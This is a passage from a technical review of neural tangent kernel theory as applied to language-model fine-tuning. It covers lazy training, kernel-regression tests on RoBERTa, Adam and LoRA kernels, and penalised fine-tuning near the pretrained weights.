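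Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to restore the fixed kernel in wide networks. One is to add a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$ on the distance from the starting parameters, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies such a penalty towards pretrained weights. The other is to give every class some probability in the target, as label smoothing does. In both cases the logits then have a finite place to settle. Plenk and colleagues linearise the logits and count the softmax as part of the loss, the same choice that made the three-token model exact. With the penalty, the linearised model's final outputs satisfy

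$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{1}{\mu}\, K(x,X)\,\big(\pi_\infty(X) - Q\big)$$

This equation defines the answer only implicitly, because the final probabilities also appear on the right-hand side. Once it is solved on the training inputs, it gives every other prediction directly. Each training example's weight is its remaining residual divided by $\mu$, so the examples that the final model fits worst have the most effect on it.

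### How far the parameters have to move

For a real network the linearised model is an approximation, and its error depends on how quickly the gradients turn. Suppose that the gradient of an output changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of distance in parameter space. At distance $s$ from the start, the linearised model's gradient is then wrong by at most $\beta s$. Adding up these errors out to a distance $d$ gives

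$$\left| f(x;\theta) - f^{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) \right| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\, d^2$$

If training must change the output by $r$ and the gradient has length $g$, the shortest route in the linearised model has length $d = r/g$. Over that distance, the gradient changes by up to $\beta r/g$, or $\beta r/g^2$ relative to its initial length.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, arrive at the same ratio by another route. They note that any network trains like its linearisation at first, and reserve the name "lazy training" for the case where the two stay close until training stops. To find when this happens, they compare how much one step reduces the loss with how much it changes the gradients. For squared loss, training is lazy if

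$$\kappa = \lVert f_0 - Y \rVert\, \frac{\lVert D^2 f_0 \rVert}{\lVert D f_0 \rVert^2} \ll 1$$

in which $Df_0$ and $D^2 f_0$ are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A small $\kappa$ is sufficient but not necessary, and a network with a large $\kappa$ may turn out to train lazily anyway.

The bound $\tfrac{\beta}{2} d^2$ compares the network and its linearisation at the same parameters. The gap is harder to bound when the two are trained separately, because an error in the outputs produces a wrong residual, which makes the next step wrong. Chizat and colleagues bound this gap for squared loss by a quantity that grows with the square of the number of steps, but for a general loss their constants can grow exponentially with training time.

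A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the output $f = ab$ is enough to show all of this. Its gradient is $(b, a)$, its kernel is $a^2 + b^2$, and its gradient changes by exactly 1 per unit of distance. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, gradient flow keeps them equal. Raising the output by 1 has very different consequences from two starting points:

| Start | $a$ and $b$ afterwards | Kernel | Change predicted by the linearised model | Actual change |
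|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = b = 10$ | 10.05 | 200 → 202 | 0.9975 | 1 |
| $a = b = 1$ | 1.414 | 2 → 4 | 0.828 | 1 |

Starting from $a = b = 10$, the kernel changes by 1% and the linear prediction is nearly perfect. Starting from $a = b = 1$, the kernel doubles and the prediction misses 17% of the change. The errors equal $\tfrac12 d^2$ in both rows, so the bound is tight here. The value of $\kappa$ is 0.005 in the first row and 0.5 in the second. If we trained the linearised model itself from $a = b = 1$, it would stop at $a = b = 1.5$, where the real product is 2.25 instead of the target of 2.

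### What makes training lazy

Large starting weights are one way to reduce $\kappa$, but three others have had more attention. The same model shows two of them, again starting from $a = b = 1$. One is to scale up the output. If $f = 100ab$, raising $f$ by 1 takes an increase of only 0.01 in $ab$, and the kernel changes by 1% instead of doubling. The other is to make a smaller change in the output. Raising $f = ab$ from 1 to 1.01 also changes the kernel by 1%.

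The third is width. Take $n$ pairs of parameters and let

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i$$

with every parameter starting at 1 or −1, and half of the products positive, so that $f$ starts at 0. The kernel starts at 2 whatever the width. To raise $f$ by 1, the parameters must together travel a distance of about 0.7, also whatever the width. But with 10,000 pairs this distance is spread over 20,000 parameters, each of which moves by about 0.005. The gradient's rate of change has fallen to $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01, so the linear prediction is off by at most 0.25%. The kernel changes by just 0.005%, because its growth in half of the pairs almost cancels its decline in the other half.

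Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved the corresponding theorem for deep networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). If the initial weights are random and every hidden layer grows infinitely wide, the tangent kernel converges to a kernel that doesn't depend on the random draw and doesn't change during training. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states the result for training up to a given time limit, so the theorem doesn't rule out the runaway logits of Yu and colleagues. Lee and colleagues extended the theorem from the outputs to the parameters. They also measured how much the kernel changes at finite width by training networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) steps. The change shrank at nearly $1/n$ as the width $n$ grew, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ that theory guarantees.

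Researchers disagree about whether width itself causes lazy training. Chizat and colleagues argue that the cause is an implicit choice of scale, and that almost any model will train lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* denies that scaling explains the effect, and points out that certain wide networks become linear within a ball of any fixed radius around their starting point. Both seem to be right about different things, judging by the model with $n$ pairs. If its sum is divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, the model still becomes linear within any fixed ball as it widens. But the gradient is then so small that gradient flow travels a distance of about $0.66\sqrt n$ to raise the output by 1, so training leaves the ball if the model is wide enough. The kernel then grows by 41% at every width.

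Lazy training is easy to analyse, but the resulting network may perform poorly. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, both normally and with the output multiplied by $10^7$, which makes training almost exactly linear. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for the VGG-11 network and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. A much simpler method using random features reaches 84.2%. The lazy networks also fit their training data poorly, with VGG-11 reaching only 61.0% accuracy on it. The researchers attribute this to poor conditioning, the same problem as with the near-duplicates, where a small eigenvalue made part of the gap close very slowly. However, these networks all started from random weights, so their frozen gradients reflected no earlier training, whereas a pretrained model's gradients already reflect a great deal.

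### The route open to pretrained models

In language model fine-tuning, a small initial residual is a more plausible reason for the kernel to stay nearly fixed than infinite width with random weights or a huge output multiplier, neither of which describes how developers fine-tune these models. If the pretrained model already does the new task fairly well, its outputs have little left to change. Its parameters then don't have to move far, so its gradients are unlikely to change direction much.

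Malladi and colleagues made this argument precise. They call a task natural if the residual on each of its examples tends to zero as the pretrained model becomes wider. They prove that fine-tuning on such tasks meets both conditions for kernel behaviour in the infinite-width limit, under some technical assumptions about the architecture. Whether a task is natural depends partly on how it is set up. A film review followed by "It was" and a choice between "great" and "terrible" resembles pretraining text, so a good model should start with a small residual. A new, randomly initialised classifier on top of the same model starts with chance-level predictions, and its residual would not vanish at any width. The theorem assumes that an infinitely wide model would solve the task perfectly before any fine-tuning. Nobody can test this directly, so Malladi and colleagues suggest checking whether the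 residual at least shrinks from a narrower pretrained model to a wider one. In few-shot experiments with RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, they observed kernel behaviour on some tasks but not others.

For cross-entropy, the residual can also be a poor guide to how far the logits must move. If the correct token starts with a probability of 0.9, its entry in the residual is only −0.1, but its logit must still gain 2.4 on the others to reach 0.99. From the 0.245 that "Canberra" had in the Australian example, it must gain 5.7. The gain needed from 0.9 is less than half of that, but it isn't small. How long training continues may therefore matter as much as how good the model was to begin with.

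### Theory on whether real models qualify

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) observes that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit. In the opposite regime, usually called rich or feature-learning, the internal representations adapt during training and the kernel changes to suit the task. Two theoretical papers from 2026 bear on which regime language models are in, though neither analyses language model fine-tuning.

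Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, study a simplified form of attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different positions in a text. They remove its softmax and all its trainable weights, which leaves an operation that turns the matrix $X$ of all training inputs into $XX^\top X$. Each input becomes a sum of all the inputs, weighted by their similarity to it. This cubes the condition number of the inputs' similarity matrix, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero eigenvalue. A two-layer network then trains on the transformed inputs. Minoza and colleagues conclude that the network's width must exceed roughly the sixth power of the original condition number, times $n \log n$ for $n$ training inputs, before its kernel comes close to the infinite-width limit. The required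 width is above $10^{24}$ for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a condition number of about 1,200, and above $10^{29}$ for CIFAR-10, while GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

These numbers are weaker evidence against a kernel account of fine-tuning than the title suggests. All the experiments train networks on images, starting from random weights. The theorem compares the kernel at initialisation with the kernel of an infinitely wide network, whereas a kernel account of fine-tuning requires only that the pretrained model's own kernel stay roughly constant during training. A kernel can be far from its infinite-width limit and still change little. The proof also relies on a matrix Bernstein inequality, which gives only an upper bound on the kernel's random deviation, so it can show that a very large width is enough but not that smaller widths fail.

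The measurements are ambiguous too. Minoza and colleagues compared the trained networks' predictions with those of the infinite-width kernel at widths up to 4,096. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the two fell from 246.2 at width 16 to 56.9 at width 4,096 for an ordinary two-layer network, while with attention it rose from 3.7 to 12.6. If a model converges to its kernel limit, this distance should shrink as width grows, so the attention model's trend is in the wrong direction. But at the largest width, the attention model was still more than four times closer to that limit than the ordinary network.

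Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, do treat pretraining followed by fine-tuning, in a model simple enough to solve. Their "diagonal linear network" multiplies each input coordinate by a coefficient, and each coefficient is a difference of two products of weights, so it consists of many copies of $ab$ side by side. Pretraining leaves large first-layer weights on the coordinates it used. Before fine-tuning, the researchers reset the second layer to a chosen size and rebalance the weights so that the output starts at zero. They then ask which solution fine-tuning selects among all those that fit the new data. The answer depends on the size of the initial weights, on their balance between the two layers, and on the size of the reset second layer:

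| Regime | Solution that fine-tuning prefers | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Small coefficients, with larger ones allowed where pretraining used the coordinate | Small initial weights, mostly in the first layer |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Small coefficients everywhere | Large initial weights or a large reset second layer |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Few nonzero coefficients | Initial weights mostly in the second layer, which is then reset to near zero |
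| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Few nonzero coefficients, preferably on coordinates that pretraining used | Intermediate balance between the layers |

The two-parameter model shows why pretraining can matter even when the kernel is fixed. A coordinate with large first-layer weights contributes more to the kernel, so a small movement of its other weights changes the output a lot, and fine-tuning uses that coordinate first. In this regime, a kernel computed on the pretrained model would predict fine-tuning well. If the reset second layer is very large, it outweighs these differences, and training is still lazy but what the network learned in pretraining is lost. Anguita and colleagues also prove that a network can't have both the strongest possible preference for sparse solutions and the strongest possible dependence on pretraining.

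They tested the theory on a ResNet by pretraining it on 98 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Making the early layers' initial weights smaller, which should encourage rich learning, improved accuracy on the new classes. They also ran small transformers on modular addition. The theory assumes squared loss, and resetting the output layer removes the small initial residual that Malladi and colleagues rely on. Language models normally keep their output layer in fine-tuning and start from whatever they already predict. So the theory shows that pretraining alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning is lazy, but it can't be used to tell which regime a given language model is in.

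### A direct test on current language models

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this approximation on published models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they inserted the actual weight change from fine-tuning into the base model's linearisation and compared the resulting predictions with those of the fine-tuned model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average amount by which the linearised model's log-probability falls below the fine-tuned model's on tokens drawn from the fine-tuned model.

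The divergence was 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained with supervised fine-tuning. At 12.7, the linearised model typically gives a token about 340,000 times less probability than the fine-tuned model does, so it is useless as a prediction. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives a reward for the correct ones, the divergence was between 0.042 and 0.125. The base model doesn't explain this contrast, because the supervised model with 17.9 and the reinforcement-learning model with 0.042 both started from Qwen3-8B-Base. In a separate measurement on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 256 samples, the tangent kernel changed only slightly under reinforcement learning and much more under supervised fine-tuning.

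A low divergence is easier to achieve if the model has barely changed, since even predicting no change would then score well. But the token-by-token correlation between linearised and actual log-probabilities was also high for reinforcement learning, and close to zero for supervised fine-tuning. The two supervised models are hard cases for linearisation because they had learned to write long chains of reasoning, which took them much further from their base models than a few dozen labelled film reviews took RoBERTa. Linearisation also began to fail for reinforcement learning when Nguyen and colleagues trained a model only on hard mathematics problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps. That model also got worse at easy problems it had previously solved.

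## Few-shot classification with RoBERTa

Malladi and colleagues ran the first broad test of the kernel account on a language model in 2023, three years before Nguyen and colleagues linearised models with billions of parameters. They took the idea from Wei and colleagues, who had used the tangent kernels of pretrained image networks for kernel regression instead of fine-tuning the networks. On several recognition tasks, the accuracy came within six percentage points of fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues asked whether this would also work for text, and whether a language model's outputs change during training as the kernel account predicts. They used RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters.

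### Fourteen tasks and a hidden word

RoBERTa learned to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Malladi and colleagues turned classification into the same task. For SST-2, a set of film reviews, they put "It was" and a hidden word after each review and compared the logits of "great" and "terrible" in that position. They also fine-tuned the model in the standard way, with a new classifier on top and no prompt. They first trained this classifier alone, so that fine-tuning the rest of the model didn't start from chance-level predictions.

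Eight of the tasks involve classifying single sentences, for example by whether a review is favourable, what kind of answer a question calls for, or what topic a news item covers. The other six involve deciding whether one sentence entails another or whether two sentences mean the same. For each task, the researchers drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They used a second sample of the same size to choose the learning rate and batch size. With 16 examples per class, a two-class task has 32 training examples, and fine-tuning took about a thousand steps.

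Comparing only a few label words keeps the kernel small. With "great" and "terrible", each pair of inputs has four kernel entries instead of billions. The largest few-shot set has 384 questions in six classes, so its training kernel has 2,304 rows and columns, which a computer can store easily.

Malladi and colleagues made kernel predictions by fitting a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples and adding the pretrained model's logits. They tuned the scale of those logits on the second sample, and could also leave them out. The kernel predictor is therefore a separately tuned method, and its success doesn't prove that fine-tuning works the same way.

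### Why a familiar task should train lazily

Malladi and colleagues expected lazy training on "natural" tasks, those for which the residual vanishes as the pretrained model grows wider. They illustrate the reason with a three-layer linear network, but the two-parameter model $f = ab$ is enough to show it. With residual $G$, one step of SGD changes $a$ by $-\eta G b$ and $b$ by $-\eta G a$. The new output is

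$$(a - \eta G b)(b - \eta G a) = ab - \eta G\,(a^2 + b^2) + \eta^2 G^2\, ab$$

The middle term is the change the kernel predicts, and the last term is the error. If the residual is a tenth as large, the predicted change is a tenth as large and the error is a hundredth as large. The gradient $(b, a)$ also changes by an amount proportional to $G$. So over a fixed number of steps, both conditions for kernel behaviour hold more closely as the residual shrinks.

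The full proof extends this to most architectures, including transformers, in the limit of infinite width. It divides the changes in output by the largest residual, since otherwise the theorem would be true simply because nothing changes. But this also means the theorem describes a model with almost nothing left to learn. RoBERTa had much more to learn. For example, its accuracy on TREC, the question-type task, rose from 27.4% to 80.3% after fine-tuning on 16 examples per class.

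Malladi and colleagues made a preliminary check of whether the residual falls with width by comparing RoBERTa-base (width 768) with RoBERTa-large (width 1,024) on nine tasks. The average residual was lower in the larger model on four tasks, the same on two and higher on three. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. A more serious problem is that the residuals are large. With two label words, a model that assigns each a probability of 0.5 has a residual of 0.5. RoBERTa-base averaged 0.32 on SST-2, and 0.48 on the entailment tasks QNLI and RTE. These values are far from zero, so if fine-tuning on these tasks is lazy, a vanishing residual can't fully explain why.

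### A kernel for Adam

The ordinary tangent kernel assumes SGD, but most developers use Adam, so Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel for the early part of Adam training. Adam's first step moves each parameter by about the learning rate $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient, a rule called SignGD. If $\eta$ is small, the gradients barely change over the next steps, so Adam's running averages stay close to the current gradient and its square, and these steps follow the same rule.

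For a model with a single output $f$ and a batch of one example $x_u$, the gradient of the loss is $G\,\nabla f(x_u)$, and its sign is $\operatorname{sign}(G)$ times the sign of $\nabla f(x_u)$. Putting this step into the first-order approximation gives

$$\Delta f(x_o) \approx -\eta\, \operatorname{sign}(G)\; \nabla f(x_o) \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla f(x_u)\big)$$

If the gradients don't change during training, the inner product on the right is a fixed kernel. It is asymmetric because only the update example's gradient passes through the sign function.

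Standard kernel regression needs a symmetric kernel. Malladi and colleagues used a special solver for the asymmetric SignGD kernel, and also tried a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients. This version counts the parameters whose two gradients agree in sign and subtracts the number whose gradients disagree. It usually did about as well, although it isn't the correct kernel for SignGD. On TREC with 16 examples per class, it scored 58.1%, while the asymmetric kernel scored 22.7%. The researchers suspect the special solver caused the gap.

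The formula for SignGD doesn't include the size of the residual, which weakens the argument about natural tasks. SGD takes a shorter step when the model's answer is nearly correct, but SignGD's step is the same length however close the answer is. The theorem for SignGD therefore also assumes that the learning rate is lower in fine-tuning than in pretraining, by a factor that matches the largest residual. Developers generally do fine-tune with lower learning rates, but they don't set them by this rule.

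The derivation also fails for larger batches, because the sign of a sum of gradients is not the sum of their signs. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general when the batch is large. SignGD itself still seems to be a good stand-in for Adam on these tasks. With 16 examples per class, it reached 87.6% on SST-2, against 88.3% for Adam, and it beat Adam on some tasks. Plain SGD also came within four points of Adam with a prompt, so results for SGD are relevant.

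### What the kernel could do

Malladi and colleagues say a task shows kernel behaviour if it meets three criteria. The kernel "solves" the task if it reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score. Linearisation holds if inserting the actual weight change into the linearised model recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The features count as fixed if the entries of the kernel change by less than 2.0 times their original size on average. They chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

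By their count, the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those showed kernel behaviour. The count of 12 is somewhat generous. Judged by average scores under SGD, the kernel missed the 90% mark on three tasks, TREC and the entailment tasks SNLI and MNLI, with both 16 and 64 examples per class. The scores for five tasks, again with SGD, show how much the results varied:

| Task | Examples per class | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Kernel | 90% of fine-tuned score |
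|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 16 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 80.1 |
| CR (product reviews) | 16 | 86.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 84.0 |
| RTE (entailment) | 16 | 53.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| TREC (question types) | 16 | 27.4 | 80.3 | 56.0 | 72.3 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 64 | 49.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 69.6 |

The prompt made a large difference. With a new classifier in place of the prompt, fine-tuning on 16 examples per class reached 79.7% on SST-2, but the kernel reached only 62.3%. When Malladi and colleagues kept the label words but removed "It was", fine-tuning still reached 88.1%, while the kernel fell to 78.3%. This comparison is better evidence for their theory than the differences between tasks, because only the wording changed. Fine-tuning can apparently adapt the model to an awkward prompt, which a kernel computed beforehand can't do.

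More training data sometimes widened the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel. On MNLI, fine-tuning with SGD beat the kernel by 6.2 points with 16 examples per class, 8.3 with 64 and 11.0 with 512. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the gap grew from 0.5 to 8.5 points over the same range. On SST-2, the gap stayed at or below one point.

A kernel that reaches similar accuracy to fine-tuning can be useful even if fine-tuning doesn't follow it step by step. In *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues used one to estimate how much each training example helps, as measured by its Shapley value, the example's average contribution when it is added to training subsets of every possible size. Computing this exactly would require fine-tuning the model on every subset, and even a sample of subsets would require a great many runs. They instead computed the kernel once for the whole dataset,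 then solved a small regression for each subset using the kernel's rows and columns for those examples. They found that the leave-one-out score, which uses only one subset, often changes sign when the other training examples change.

### How loose the thresholds are

On some tasks, the model would pass the first criterion without any fine-tuning. On CR, RoBERTa scored 86.2% before fine-tuning, already above the pass mark of 84.0%. The kernel scored 93.2%, well above both. On RTE, fine-tuning raised accuracy by only seven points from near chance, so the kernel had little improvement to match.

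Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar predictions either. On SST-2, the fine-tuned model was wrong on 11.0% of reviews and the kernel on 11.7%. If they were never wrong on the same review, they would disagree on 22.7% of reviews. Meeting the criterion is therefore weak evidence that the kernel can predict how fine-tuning will change a particular answer, as influence estimates require.

The second criterion is more relevant because it tests the fine-tuned weights directly. With Adam and 16 examples per class, the linearised model raised accuracy on SST-2 from 79.0% to 87.5%, about 91% of the gain from fine-tuning. But a model can also pass while missing much of the gain. On SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades, linearisation with 64 examples per class recovered 65% of the gain. And because accuracy depends only on which label word has the highest logit, the logits can be badly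 wrong without affecting accuracy.

The limit of 2.0 on kernel change is the weakest of the three. If every entry of the kernel fell to zero, the distance would be 1.0 and the kernel would still pass. If every entry reversed its sign, so that examples that had helped each other now hurt each other, the distance would be 2.0. The measured distances were usually much smaller. Under SGD, the average for SST-2 was 0.39 with 16 examples per class and 0.66 with 64. An average of 0.66 still means that a typical entry changed by about two-thirds, although entries that start near zero can inflate the average.

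On SNLI, the kernel passed this test even though the linear account failed. With Adam and 64 examples per class, the distance was 0.62, well under the limit. But the linearised model raised accuracy only from 49.8% to 56.9%, while fine-tuning raised it to 76.9%.

Despite these problems, the results still hold for the simplest sentiment tasks, where the kernel and the linearised model both came close to the fine-tuned scores. The count of eight tasks depends much more on the chosen thresholds.

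### Why some tasks failed

Five tasks (TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA) consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor prompts. For TREC, the prompt is only a hidden word and a colon before the question, and the model must choose among words such as "Entity" and "Location". For MNLI and SNLI, the label word goes between the two sentences, and "Maybe" often makes the result ungrammatical. For QNLI, "Yes" or "No" follows a question that often has no yes-or-no answer. For MPQA, the task is to classify opinions as positive or negative, but the texts are often only a word or two long, so the prompt's "It was" doesn't follow them naturally.

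The scores on TREC support this explanation. With 64 examples per class, the kernel reached 77.8% using the prompt and 81.9% using a new classifier and no prompt. The prompt helped the kernel on most other tasks, so the TREC prompt was probably bad.

The entailment results are harder to explain. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa scored 48.1% on MNLI and 49.8% on SNLI, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. Under the theory, lazy training should have been more likely on these tasks than on QNLI and RTE, where the model was nearly guessing. However, the kernel did better on QNLI and RTE, even though RTE uses the same sentence template as MNLI. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge "a deeper mystery" here.

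The linearised model also failed to describe fine-tuning on AG News, the news-topic task, but for a different reason. The kernel nearly matched fine-tuning's accuracy there, with 83.6% against 84.0% for Adam at 16 examples per class. Malladi and colleagues think that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate could have solved the task while staying in the lazy regime. They used the learning rate with the best validation accuracy, which was larger and took the model out of that regime. Whether fine-tuning is lazy therefore depends on the training settings as well as the task and the pretrained model, and developers normally choose those settings for performance.

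### LoRA as a random projection

Malladi and colleagues also used the kernel to explain why LoRA works almost as well as full fine-tuning. Consider one layer that multiplies its input $v$ by a matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the result $Wv$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta v^\top$, so in full fine-tuning this layer adds

$$(\delta_o \cdot \delta_u)\,(v_o \cdot v_u)$$

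to the kernel between the observed and the update example. LoRA replaces $W$ by $W_0 + BA$, with $B$ starting at zero. At that point, changing $A$ has no effect on the output, so only $B$ has a nonzero gradient. That gradient is $\delta (Av)^\top$, and the layer's contribution becomes

$$(\delta_o \cdot \delta_u)\,(A v_o \cdot A v_u)$$

The only difference is that the random matrix $A$ has compressed the layer inputs from their full width to $r$ numbers each. A random projection roughly preserves inner products if $r$ is large enough and $A$ has the right scale. This is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, and it leads to the theorem that LoRA approximately preserves the kernel. If the squared lengths of $v$ and $\delta$ are at most $c$, the probability that any entry among $N$ examples is wrong by $c^2\varepsilon$ or more is at most

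$$4N^2 e^{-(\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^3)\, r/4}$$

This bound guarantees nothing at practical ranks. Malladi and colleagues trained LoRA with rank 8, for which the expression exceeds 1 even for a single pair of examples and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With 32 training examples, the rank would have to be about 360, nearly half of RoBERTa's width, to give 95% confidence that no entry is off by half of $c^2$. The proof also treats $B$ as zero throughout training, but in practice $B$ changes, and $A$ then starts to train too. Malladi and colleagues also point out that the theorem can explain LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning is itself lazy.

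LoRA did better than the bound requires. With 16 examples per class, the rank-8 kernel scored 88.1% on SST-2 and the full kernel 88.3%, though the gap was larger on RTE, at 56.2% and 60.0%. One likely reason LoRA did better than the bound is that each adapted layer has its own random matrix, so some of the errors cancel when the layers' contributions are added. *RoCoFT* (2024) directly compares the kernel matrices for a related method that trains only some rows or columns of the weight matrices. On tasks with 64 examples per class, the kernel for a single row or column mostly differed from the full kernel by 5–15%. This suggests that training far fewer parameters can leave the kernel largely intact, although RoCoFT restricts the weight updates differently from LoRA.

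### From label words to free text

Choosing between "great" and "terrible" is an unusually favourable case for a linear approximation, because the model fills only one position and only a few logits matter. A written answer may have hundreds of tokens, each chosen from tens of thousands of alternatives, and the approximation errors at every position add up in the answer's log-probability. The theorem about natural tasks covers decoders, which write text from left to right, but Malladi and colleagues tested only RoBERTa.

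*LESS* (2024), which proposes a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, discusses whether these findings carry over to instruction tuning. Instructions resemble prompts, but the answers are much longer than label words, and the gradients change substantially at the start of training. The changing gradients don't by themselves rule out kernel behaviour, because the loss gradient includes the residual, which changes as the model learns even if the tangent kernel is constant. Settling the question would require measuring the kernel directly, which *LESS* describes as too challenging for instruction tuning.

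Wang, Liu and colleagues later measured kernels in decoders in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on medical, financial, legal and psychological tasks, using answers with written-out reasoning. They treated the kernel matrices before and during training as vectors and computed the cosine similarity between them. Over ten epochs of LoRA training, the similarity was mostly above 0.99. Full fine-tuning on the financial task lowered it only slightly, to about 0.985 for Qwen3-8B. The similarity also stayed above 0.99 in most runs with two other models, and for Llama even after 50 epochs.

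Cosine similarity ignores the size of the kernel, so a kernel that doubled would still score 1. The researchers prove that this need not matter much, because a larger kernel acts like a higher learning rate. But under their theorem, even at a similarity of 0.99, the part of each update that the original kernel can't explain can be as large as 14% of an upper limit on the update's size, and the update itself may be much smaller than that limit.

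The cosine can also stay high when a kernel changes in ways that matter. Suppose half of a kernel's entries are 9 and half are 11, and training reshuffles them completely. The cosine between the old and new matrices is still about 0.99, because both consist mostly of a constant 10. If the training examples push the output up and down equally, the effects of this constant cancel and only the differences between entries matter, so the original kernel would predict nothing useful.

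Nguyen and colleagues' kernel measurements in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct look less favourable to supervised fine-tuning. They measured the relative change in each kernel entry, much as Malladi and colleagues had, and restricted the kernel to the feed-forward layers. The high cosines in Llama and Qwen3 don't contradict this, since relative change includes growth in the kernel that a cosine ignores. The two studies also used different training, so they don't show whether the same run would pass both tests.

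*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the fixed-kernel analysis to networks that contain a transformer decoder and start from pretrained weights. As in the theorem by Malladi and colleagues, the kernel becomes constant only as the width goes to infinity.

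## LoRA fine-tuning held close to the pretrained weights

Infinite width would keep the kernel constant, but no real model has it. A developer who wants lazy training can instead stop the parameters from moving far. Afzal and colleagues do this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* by adding a penalty to the training loss $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

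A larger $\lambda$ holds the parameters closer to their starting values $\theta_0$. With LoRA, $\theta$ contains only the entries of the added matrices $A$ and $B$. Malladi and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning is lazy, whereas Afzal and colleagues try to make it lazy and then use the kernel to predict how well fine-tuning will work.

### When the penalty applies

At each step, the penalty pulls the parameters back towards $\theta_0$ by $\eta\lambda$ times their distance from it. This can raise the training loss if the better solutions lie further out. Afzal and colleagues therefore apply the pull only when

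$$\nabla \mathcal{R}(\theta) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0) \ge 0$$

If this inner product is positive, moving further out in the same direction would raise the loss, so moving back lowers it. If it is negative, the method skips the pull. The paper proves that with this rule, the training loss never rises under squared loss and very small steps.

The rule makes the penalty weaker than $\lambda$ suggests. After the first small step, the parameters have moved directly opposite the gradient, so the inner product is negative and the penalty is off. If one test covered all the parameters, the penalty would never act on an exactly linear model trained by gradient flow on squared loss. In practice the penalty does act, because curvature, random batches and Adam make the path less direct and Afzal and colleagues apply the test to each trainable parameter separately.

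### Two bounds

The main theorems treat the simpler case in which the penalty is always on. Suppose that the training outputs change by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance in parameter space, and that their gradients change by at most $\beta$. Let $\rho = \lVert f_0(X) - Y \rVert$ be the size of the initial residual and $t$ the training time, meaning the learning rate times the number of steps. The distance moved then satisfies

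$$\lVert \theta_t - \theta_0 \rVert \le 2\ell\rho\; \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

The loss pushes the parameters away from their starting values at a speed of at most $2\ell\rho$, while the penalty pulls them back at $\lambda$ times their distance from those values. At a distance of $2\ell\rho/\lambda$, the pull matches the maximum push, so the parameters never move farther than that. Without the penalty, the bound is $2\ell\rho t$, which keeps growing with training time $t$.

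The second bound concerns the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of a linearised model trained separately:

$$\lVert f_t(X) - f^{\text{lin}}_t(X) \rVert \le 2\ell^2\rho \left( \frac{4\beta\rho}{\lambda} + 1 \right)\left( t - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda} \right)$$

This bound keeps rising in proportion to $t$ even after the distance stops growing, because the linearised model in the proof is trained without the penalty. That model converges to the targets, while the penalty keeps the real model from reaching them, so the two can differ even if the real model is perfectly linear.

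For example, the one-parameter model $f = \theta$ starts at 0 and has a target of 1. Under a penalty of $\lambda = 2$, training stops at 0.5, while the unpenalised linearised model reaches 1. The final gap is 0.5, even though the model has no curvature. With $\lambda = 18$, training stops at 0.1 and the gap widens to 0.9. The bound is also very loose here, since for $\lambda = 2$ it allows a gap of 19 at $t = 10$.

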